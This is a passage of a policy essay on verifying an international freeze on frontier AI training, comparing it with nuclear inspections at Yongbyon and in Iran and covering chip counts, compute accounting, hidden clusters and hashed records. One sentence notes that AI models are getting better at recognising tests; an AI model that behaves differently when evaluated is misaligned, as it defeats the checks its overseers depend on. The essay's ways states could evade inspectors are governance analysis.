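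On 1 September the IAEA told its members that it could not establish the current size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stock. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) noted that the agency's estimate of 440.9 kilograms still described the stock as of 13 June 2025. Eight days later the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure. Iran's ambassador said that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

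Besides the known stock, the uncertainty covers another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

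In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials told Furlong they expected verifying the uranium after such a long gap to be slow and to depend on the access Iran allowed. Unlike the short-lived isotopes in North Korea's spent fuel, enriched uranium keeps its composition almost indefinitely, so inspectors could still measure it accurately years from now. But Iran could move it, divide it or enrich it further in the meantime, and without seals or cameras inspectors would have no record of what had happened to it since June 2025.

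## What an AI freeze would watch and what it would leave unaccounted for

Some researchers want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. Their proposals resemble the 1994 freeze in that the equipment would stay in place under inspection. Past activity would also be hard to account for, because any country that joined would already own chips, trained models and research results that outsiders could not list with confidence.

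Proponents of an AI freeze want to stop large-scale training, in which developers run huge amounts of data through specialised chips to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The size of a training run is the number of operations, or calculations, that the chips perform. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Using a finished model is called inference, and each answer takes far less computing than training did.

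### What the proposals would halt

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, but larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so most proposals limit the size of training runs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call their version a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

The fullest text of an AI freeze is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They regard superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval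 from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

The draft measures computing power against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each country would also submit a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. It would need approval to move chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

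By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s need about a week for a run of 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁴ would take about two years, so a cluster just under the limit could break the ban only very slowly.

### Watching the declared sites

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework from the IAEA. States would declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for, and inspectors would check that the declarations were correct and complete. They divide this into four tasks:

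- confirm that operators really did the computing they declared
- test whether the declared models, data and code follow the rules
- rule out undeclared work on declared clusters
- rule out undeclared clusters

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task inspectors did worst, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

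| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips sign a record of the jobs they run | Current features are probably hackable | Tampering by the chip's maker or owner |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Encrypted traffic, or traffic that bypasses the tap |
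| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' activity with the declared jobs and re-run samples | Several technical problems are unsolved | Small jobs within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Could start soon | A small, loyal group |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare what staff tell them with the declaration | Could start soon | People who lie well |
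| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Already exists | Well-guarded projects |

Like the motor sensors at Yongbyon, power meters show how hard machines are working but not what they produce. Baker and colleagues would use them for "compute accounting", in which inspectors compare the hours a site's chips ran with the hours its declared jobs should have needed. A large surplus of hours run would suggest that somebody had used the chips for undeclared work.

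The result depends on the chip efficiency that inspectors assume. Suppose an operator declares 10²⁵ operations of permitted inference, and inspectors assume the chips reach 50 per cent of their peak speed. If the chips actually reach 55 per cent, the operator can finish the declared work in about nine-tenths of the allotted time. In the remaining time, it could run another 10²⁴ operations, which is the draft treaty's limit for a training run. Inspectors could prevent this by assuming a higher efficiency, but then an honest operator with slower software could not account for all its chips' running time.

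Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the most detail. But a design flaw in a chip is usually permanent, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a simpler restriction. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas sending text answers takes very little. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. Like a seal, this would restrict the operator without revealing secrets. It would become less effective as developers learned to train models over slower connections.

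The three layers that rely on people benefit from the size of AI projects. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send staff on regular short visits to a building that inspectors control, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. This would work less well as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a company is doing.

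Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require modified hardware. Scher and Thiergart think that most methods need years of development but that greater access for inspectors could often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

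The IAEA used roughly these tools at Yongbyon, and they would work about as well for showing that nobody had removed any chips. They would be less useful for showing that training had stopped. Inspectors can see when a reactor is idle, but an AI data centre under the draft treaty would stay busy with permitted work, and from outside, chips training a model look much like chips answering questions. Inspectors could be as sure as they were at Yongbyon only if the operator switched the chips off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a complete shutdown as the last resort for this reason.

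### Models already trained

As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models that had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Developers had published the weights of many of them, and no government could recall published weights. The draft treaty would leave these models in use but ban further training of them that takes more than 10²³ operations.

Accounting for plutonium is a poor guide to accounting for AI models because model weights can be copied. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90, would hold 14 copies. Handing over 6 kilograms of plutonium would have left North Korea with 6 kilograms less, but a government could hand over a secret model and keep an identical one. Inspectors could never show that they had found the last copy.

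Nuclear inspectors could weigh plutonium. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Testing a model shows some of what it can do but, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cannot currently set an upper limit on its abilities. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. An unexplained jump in ability would still be a reason to investigate, if inspectors had access to the model.

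Past training runs would also be hard to reconstruct. A chip holds no lasting record like the one in Yongbyon's graphite. Its wear might show roughly how long it had run, but not what it had computed. The main evidence would be files such as code, training data and logs, which an operator can delete or rewrite in minutes.

Some of this evidence may never have existed, because some AI companies offer customers a service that stores none of their data. They do this more for privacy than to save money. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing inference data would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. Unlike North Korea's short-lived isotopes, digital records can last indefinitely if their owner keeps them.

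### Research already known

The draft treaty would also restrict research, because better methods weaken any limit on operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would match what had previously taken 10²⁶. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

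Much of this research needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster, and Scher considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Larger experiments would be easier to notice, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a larger one.

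Scher lists 28 ways to check that restricted research has stopped, including interviews, search warrants and automated code reviews. Most concern work done after an agreement takes effect. Interviews, for example, would aim to establish whether researchers had done forbidden work since then, but would not produce a list of what each country's researchers already knew. Governments could try to stop that knowledge from spreading, but it often consists of small ideas that are hard to protect.

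One of Scher's methods could expose some of the hidden knowledge. Inspectors would review the code of every training run on monitored chips for techniques that nobody had published or declared. In 1992, surface swipes pointed to undeclared reprocessing in a similar way. The code reviews would miss any secret techniques that a government used only on secret chips.

Monitors of the 1994 freeze did not have to account for what North Korea's engineers knew, because the engineers could not make new plutonium without a reactor. AI researchers also need chips to use what they know, but better methods let them do more with the same chips. Secret knowledge therefore makes a hidden cluster more dangerous. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, particularly once AI can do most of the research. At that point a government would need only the chips, without a large team of experts who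 might reveal the project.

### Chips already bought

New chips are easier to follow than nuclear equipment. Belfield found that each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if this worked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

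That one search would be the equivalent of accounting for North Korea's early plutonium. The best public figures on AI chip sales come from the research group Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the group estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to estimate the world's stock at 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

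Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest data centres covers only 15 per cent of the stock, though it was never meant to include smaller sites. Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because these sites need unusually large cooling equipment for their size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that identified every data centre above that size in its test images and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

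These limits apply to owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger size would be hard to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether seabed data centres could work at the scale that large training runs need. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build them, so a government that hired one would risk the secret getting out.

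Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on chips rather than buildings, since developers may be able to combine many small sites in one training run. Inspectors would have to trace chips sold before an agreement through sales and shipping records, customs data and the people involved. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge.

#### What 25,000 hidden chips could do

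Suppose a government fails to declare 25,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is a cautious assumption. It is about a fifth of the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and leaves a wide margin for chips that are waiting for data or out of order. Together the chips perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

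10²⁶ ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

| Size of run, in operations | Where the figure comes from | Time on 25,000 hidden chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the draft treaty | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | Common threshold for extra government scrutiny in 2024, according to Belfield | 116 days |
| 10²⁷ | Highest ban among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare | 3.2 years |

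The draft treaty's arithmetic implies that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed the hidden cluster would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 46 days and one of 10²⁷ in about 15 months.

Hidden chips are therefore more like a hidden reactor than hidden plutonium. If North Korea had concealed 8 kilograms of plutonium before 1992, it would still have had 8 kilograms when the freeze collapsed. In eight years, the length of the freeze, 25,000 hidden chips could complete 25 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, if the chips lasted that long. Each run would produce a model that the government could copy, and later runs could use better methods.

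A hidden cluster would also have some of a reactor's disadvantages. It would need a steady supply of power, and 25,000 H100s would give off about 25 megawatts of heat, about as much as the small reactor at Yongbyon. Satellites should spot that much heat coming from a single undisguised building. Five sites with 5,000 chips each would draw about 5 megawatts apiece, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Training would be slower over long-distance links, but Scher and Thiergart already regard sites of about this size as a serious concern.

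By the same arithmetic, a government that openly abandoned the agreement could use a million declared chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations about three days after expelling the inspectors. North Korea would have needed weeks just to unpack its spent fuel. Scher and colleagues accept that this warning time may be too short, and describe letting the chips continue to exist as a compromise with what governments might agree to.

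#### What a 5 per cent error would hide

Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site almost exactly, but the estimate of how many chips the country had acquired would be uncertain. The table shows how many chips a 5 per cent error in that estimate would cover. The American figure is based on 71 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, because Epoch AI put the five largest US cloud companies' share of the world's computing power at 71 per cent at the end of 2025. It is only a rough guide to a national total, because those companies also have data centres abroad and other American owners have chips too.

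| Stock | Chips | 5 per cent of the stock | Time those chips need for 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips attributed to China | 1.12 million | 56,000 | 52 days |
| Five largest US cloud companies | About 14.3 million | About 720,000 | 4 days |
| World | 20.2 million | About 1 million | 3 days |

Even the smallest of these errors is more than twice the size of the hidden cluster in the example. To notice 25,000 missing chips, inspectors would have to know the Chinese total to within about 2 per cent and the American total to within 0.2 per cent. If 5 per cent were the standard deviation of the estimate, the rule that Acton applied to plutonium would mean that inspectors could reliably detect a shortfall in China only if it reached about 185,000 chips, enough to finish the run in 16 days.

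A 5 per cent error would also be much smaller than the errors in public estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 of its A100 chips in the first quarter of 2022, with a likely range of 113,000 to 191,000, or from 23 per cent below the central figure to 30 per cent above it. It estimates that Google DeepMind had the computing power of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Errors partly cancel when separate estimates are added together, and governments could make better estimates using manufacturers' delivery records. But some sales went through resellers or smugglers, and a government hiding chips would have a reason to falsify its own records.

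The timing of an agreement also matters more for AI chips than it did for a fixed stock of old plutonium. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the same percentage error would cover three times as much computing power after one such year. Once inspectors tracked every new chip, the number of hidden chips would stop growing and their share of the total would shrink. Scher and colleagues argue that the shrinking share would offer little reassurance, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips.

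## Whether an AI agreement should postpone the accounting

In 1994 the United States took a freeze and let the accounting wait. The argument for doing so depends on five premises:

- A party's current activity is more dangerous than what it has already made.
- Inspectors can confirm that the activity has stopped without knowing the past.
- Evidence of the past will survive until inspectors examine it.
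- The unknown past has an upper limit.
- The later check will really happen.

The later check never happened at Yongbyon, though the other four premises held at least partly. For AI, whether the premises hold depends on what inspectors would be accounting for. Trained models, training records and research results are products of past work, as North Korea's separated plutonium was. Chips are past purchases too, but their owner can keep using them to train new models. Postponing the chip count would therefore leave part of the current activity outside the freeze.

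### Testing the premises for AI

If governments compare only models, current activity is clearly the larger danger, because they have some experience of the models already in use and none of larger ones. Hidden chips complicate the comparison. If China froze 1,095,000 of its 1.12 million chips and hid the other 25,000, the freeze would idle about 98 per cent of its computing power. By the calculation that favoured the 1994 freeze, Washington should then hold out for an immediate accounting only if it were about 98 per cent sure of getting one.

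But that calculation counts all chips equally, and the people who want an AI freeze mostly fear a single training run that goes too far. The 25,000 hidden chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. If one such run is the danger, idling the other 98 per cent of chips reduces the risk by much less than 98 per cent.

Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was switched off without knowing what it had done before, but they could not verify a freeze across a whole country without knowing how many chips it owned. To confirm that a chip was running an approved model, they would also need a record identifying that model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows existing models only a limited amount of further training, and nobody could enforce that limit without a list of those models.

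Records of chip sales and shipments should last longer than the evidence in North Korea's cooling pond did, if their holders keep them. Because the records are spread among companies and customs offices in several countries, a government hiding chips could not easily falsify them all. But companies discard old paperwork, so the parties would need to collect the records early.

Outsiders could calculate an upper limit on a country's past AI training, but it would be too high to be useful. Reactor physics limited North Korea's hidden plutonium to about 13 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs. China's 1.12 million chips, at the speed assumed for the hidden ones, could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, enough for 140 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Outsiders would not know how many of those runs had taken place, or what the resulting models could do. Companies may already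 have models whose abilities are unknown to outsiders. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely.

The weakest premise is that the later check will happen. North Korea never allowed the accounting it had promised in 1994, and the 2007 accord broke down over verification. Iran met its deadlines in 2015, but the IAEA closed the file with some answers incomplete. An AI freeze would also give a party with a secret model a lasting reason to resist the check. Such a model soon falls behind while companies are racing, but under a freeze it might stay ahead for years because nobody else could lawfully train a better one.

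An agreement could therefore postpone the accounting for models, training records and research, as long as it protected the evidence, but it could not safely postpone the chip count. Inspectors would need to start the count on the day the freeze began, though they could finish it later.

### The case for a quick freeze

The strongest objection to requiring full declarations before a freeze, as some governments might want, is that developers would keep advancing in the meantime. Computing power and methods have each recently improved about threefold a year, and at those rates developers' effective capacity would grow ninefold in a year of negotiations. South Africa cooperated fully and its accounting still took two years, long enough for an 81-fold increase. The 2 per cent of chips left out of an early freeze in the example above is a small loss by comparison.

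Waiting would also make the accounting harder. Scher and colleagues expect that the longer governments delay, the more widely AI chips will spread and the less the supply chain will depend on a few companies. Both changes would weaken the best method of counting chips. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI progress.

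Demanding full declarations first might also prevent an agreement. A complete list of a country's data centres would show a rival where to aim spies or missiles, and a complete list of models and methods would show who was ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If an early accounting showed that China was further behind than it had thought, its government would have less reason to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so Washington would want both sides to stop at once.

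Governments may also have only a short time to act. Baker and colleagues note that rival powers cooperated quickly and deeply after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI disaster might create a similar opening, and negotiators who insisted on verifying every past training run could miss it.

These arguments are convincing for models and past research but less so for chips, because a government can list its chips without revealing what it has done with them. The list would still expose the locations of data centres, but satellites can already find the large ones. A government that refused to provide the list would be asking its rival to stop on trust.

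### Terms that would make the later check possible

Negotiators in a hurry tend to leave out whatever the other side resists. At Yongbyon, most of the omissions concerned the accounting. The table lists seven terms an AI agreement would need and the difficulty each is meant to prevent.

| Term | What happened at Yongbyon | What an AI agreement could require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline inventory at signature | Nobody had an independent count of the graphite blocks North Korea had made | Each party lists its chips by serial number and the models it has in service |
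| Express duty to preserve records | The text did not mention preservation | Each party keeps named types of file for a fixed period |
| Trigger set by date | The accounting waited for a construction project that ran years late | One date to start the accounting and another to finish |
| Stated tolerance | Nobody had agreed how much plutonium could stay unexplained | A maximum number of unexplained chips |
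| Stated consequence for an honest correction | North Korea could not know whether an admission would cost it the reactors | A period for penalty-free corrections |
| Benefits withheld until the check is done | North Korea stopped expecting the reactors | Instalments, with the largest after the accounting |
| Access beyond declared sites | North Korea kept inspectors out of two suspected waste sites | A yearly quota of short-notice inspections anywhere |

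Scher and Thiergart would establish the baseline by having governments report where their chips were on a starting date and having inspectors check the reports. The draft treaty allows 120 days for moving clusters to declared sites, and a government could use that time to hide chips, since 25,000 would fit in about 250 shipping containers. The inventory should therefore describe each party's holdings on a date before the negotiations became public, so that inspectors could compare it with sales records from the same period.

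A duty to preserve records should name the files, because a general promise of cooperation leaves room for the argument that North Korea made for eight years. For a training run, the important files are the code, the list of training data, the log of the run and the copies of the model saved during training. The duty could apply only to very large runs. Baker and colleagues limit their verification proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt universities and small companies.

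The parties to an AI agreement could set a calendar date for interviews and document reviews, which need no new devices. Negotiators might still want the accounting to wait for better technology. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant monitoring device for AI chips in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But if the accounting could start only once every data centre had such devices, an engineering delay would postpone it, as the missing turbine generators did at Kumho.

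If the accounting were due on a fixed date, a party might object to owing it even if the other side had delivered nothing. That was a difficulty in 1994, when the main benefit was a power station, which takes years to build. An AI agreement could offer export licences, which need only an official's signature, so it could set dates for its benefits too.

#### How many missing chips to tolerate

A tolerance for chips should be a number, not a percentage, because a small percentage of a national stock can still be enough for a dangerous run. One way to choose the number is to decide how long the missing chips should need for a dangerous run. If they must need at least a year for 10²⁶ operations, at the speed assumed earlier, the limit is

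10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 7,900 chips

The 7,900 chips are 0.7 per cent of those attributed to China. If methods kept improving threefold a year, then a year later 7,900 chips could match the result in four months, so the limit would have to fall to about 2,600. To detect 7,900 missing chips reliably, inspectors would need an estimate of the national total with a standard deviation of about 2,400 chips, or 0.2 per cent. Public estimates are far less accurate than that.

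Inspectors would therefore have to judge a government's conduct as well as apply a numerical tolerance. They might accept a gap of several thousand chips from a government that had opened its purchase records and let them interview staff, but treat the same gap as a violation if the government had refused. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation when a state does not cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusing to cooperate a breach in itself.

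#### Making it worthwhile to admit a mistake

Suppose a government gains V by keeping its hidden chips and loses L if inspectors find them, which they do with probability *q*. If it can correct its declaration without penalty, it does better to admit the chips when

*q* × L > (1 − *q*) × V, or *q* > V / (V + L)

If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. But if an admission brings the same penalty as being caught, keeping quiet is better whatever the chance of discovery. North Korea may have reasoned this way.

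The penalty-free period needs an end date, and it should end sooner for any site that inspectors ask to visit. Otherwise a government could hide chips, admit to them only when inspectors were about to find them, and still keep the chips, though under monitoring.

#### What to withhold

Withholding benefits is harder when both sides freeze. Under the 1994 agreement, the United States could withhold reactor parts without affecting the freeze. In an AI agreement, each side mainly wants the other to stop, and neither can withhold its own freeze without ending the deal. They would need a separate benefit to release after the accounting.

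Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, but their value to China as a reward is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while it built up its own chip industry. Selling chips would also give inspectors more to track, although the new chips would arrive with complete records. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions against countries that stay out. Salib would have Washington threaten to restrict trade if China refused a mutual deal. A threat might persuade China to sign, but it would work less well than a benefit at the accounting stage, because carrying it out would probably end the agreement.

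#### Inspecting undeclared sites

Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections, which are visits to places that a government has not declared, among their ways of finding chips. An agreement should set the notice period and the number of these inspections allowed each year. A site with 1,000 chips would fill only ten containers, so a government given two weeks' notice could empty it before inspectors arrived. A yearly quota would reassure governments that inspectors could not roam through their military bases, but a cheat could wait until inspectors had used it up. Letting inspectors carry unused inspections over to the next year would reduce that risk.

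### Depositing fingerprints of records

A party can use a cryptographic hash function to commit itself to its records at signature while keeping them secret until the accounting. The function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function always produces a 32-byte fingerprint, whether the file is a one-page log or 140 gigabytes of model weights. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

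The procedure would have five steps:

1. The operator gathers its training logs, code, lists of training data, saved copies of models and final weights.
2. It adds a long random string to each file and computes the fingerprint. Without the random string, a rival could guess a short record, such as the size of a run, and check the guess against the fingerprint.
3. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair, then repeats this until only one remains.
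4. It gives this final fingerprint to the other party, which records the date.
5. At the accounting, the operator hands over the files that inspectors ask for, with the random strings and the intermediate fingerprints needed to recompute the final one.

Because of the pairing, the operator can reveal one file without revealing the rest. For about a million files, the proof consists of 20 intermediate fingerprints, or 640 bytes. If the value recomputed from the file and these fingerprints matches the deposited one, the file existed in exactly that form on the day of the deposit.

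Depositing a fingerprint of the records would solve a problem that the IAEA never overcame at Yongbyon: how to establish when a log book had been written if inspectors were seeing it for the first time. A deposit is also less intrusive than the seals that North Korea refused, because no inspector enters the building. A party that wanted to delay the accounting would have few grounds for refusing, since the fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents of the records.

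A fingerprint does not preserve the file. The operator could delete its logs and say that a disk had failed. The agreement should treat a deposited file that nobody can produce as a missing record, with a stated consequence. Storage cost would be a poor excuse for failing to keep the files. Saving a 140-gigabyte model 1,000 times during training would take 140 terabytes, which would fit on 70 of the $90 drives that Baker and colleagues price. The extra data needed to resume training from each copy might multiply that a few times, but storage would still cost very little compared with training.

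The deposit also cannot show that the records were true when the operator made the fingerprints. Inspectors could test this by re-running parts of the training, starting from one saved copy of the model, applying the recorded data and code, and checking whether the result came close to the next copy. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, re-running 60 segments chosen at random would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time. But someone might design code and data specifically to pass such a test, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved weakness.

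Inspectors cannot tell from a fingerprint whether a deposit is complete. If a government left out a secret training run, the fingerprint would still be valid for the files it did deposit. Inspectors could apply compute accounting to past years, perhaps with the help of old electricity bills, but an operator could explain a gap by saying that the chips had been idle. This check would also cover only chips that inspectors knew about, which is another reason to count the chips at the start.

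Fingerprints of weights also identify only exact copies, because changing one weight out of 70 billion changes the fingerprint. Inspectors could use a fingerprint to confirm that a company was running the model it had declared, but not to recognise a slightly altered copy elsewhere.

A long postponement adds the risk that the function used to fingerprint records will become insecure. In 2017, 22 years after the US government adopted an older function, SHA-1, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. If that became possible for the function used in an agreement, a party depositing new records could prepare an honest file and a false one with the same fingerprint, and later reveal whichever suited it. The parties could reduce the risk by fingerprinting every deposit with two unrelated functions.

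### US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China are not yet close to the point where such terms would apply. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that former American officials thought the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That possibility also gives Beijing a reason to disclose little.

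During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would take place in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent later said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

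The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it works only if the government that has the incident chooses to report it. It gives neither side a way to check the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said the technology should stay under human control. Trump also told reporters they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not say what these were. Thorbecke describes China's official account as a single line about cooperating on security risks and keeping AI under human control. Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans to be involved in any major military action that uses AI. This is the most specific commitment from the meeting, but according to Udinmwen's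 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how it would work.

None of these announcements includes a freeze, a declaration of chips or an inspection. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

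Companies and researchers have moved a little further than governments. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments about a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology that a slowdown would need. On 24 November American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries.

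Thorbecke thinks that appeals to each country's self-interest are more likely to make progress than a formal accord. She points to the Chinese company Tencent, which published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of its most serious risks. But according to one analysis she cites, only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. Such reports also cover only the models a company chooses to release, so they could not replace an accounting.

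Depositing fingerprints would fit this voluntary approach. Companies in both countries could start now, without a treaty and without showing anyone their files. The dialogue on model testing could settle which records to include and who should hold the deposits. If the two governments later agreed to a freeze, inspectors would then have dated evidence from before the negotiations began.
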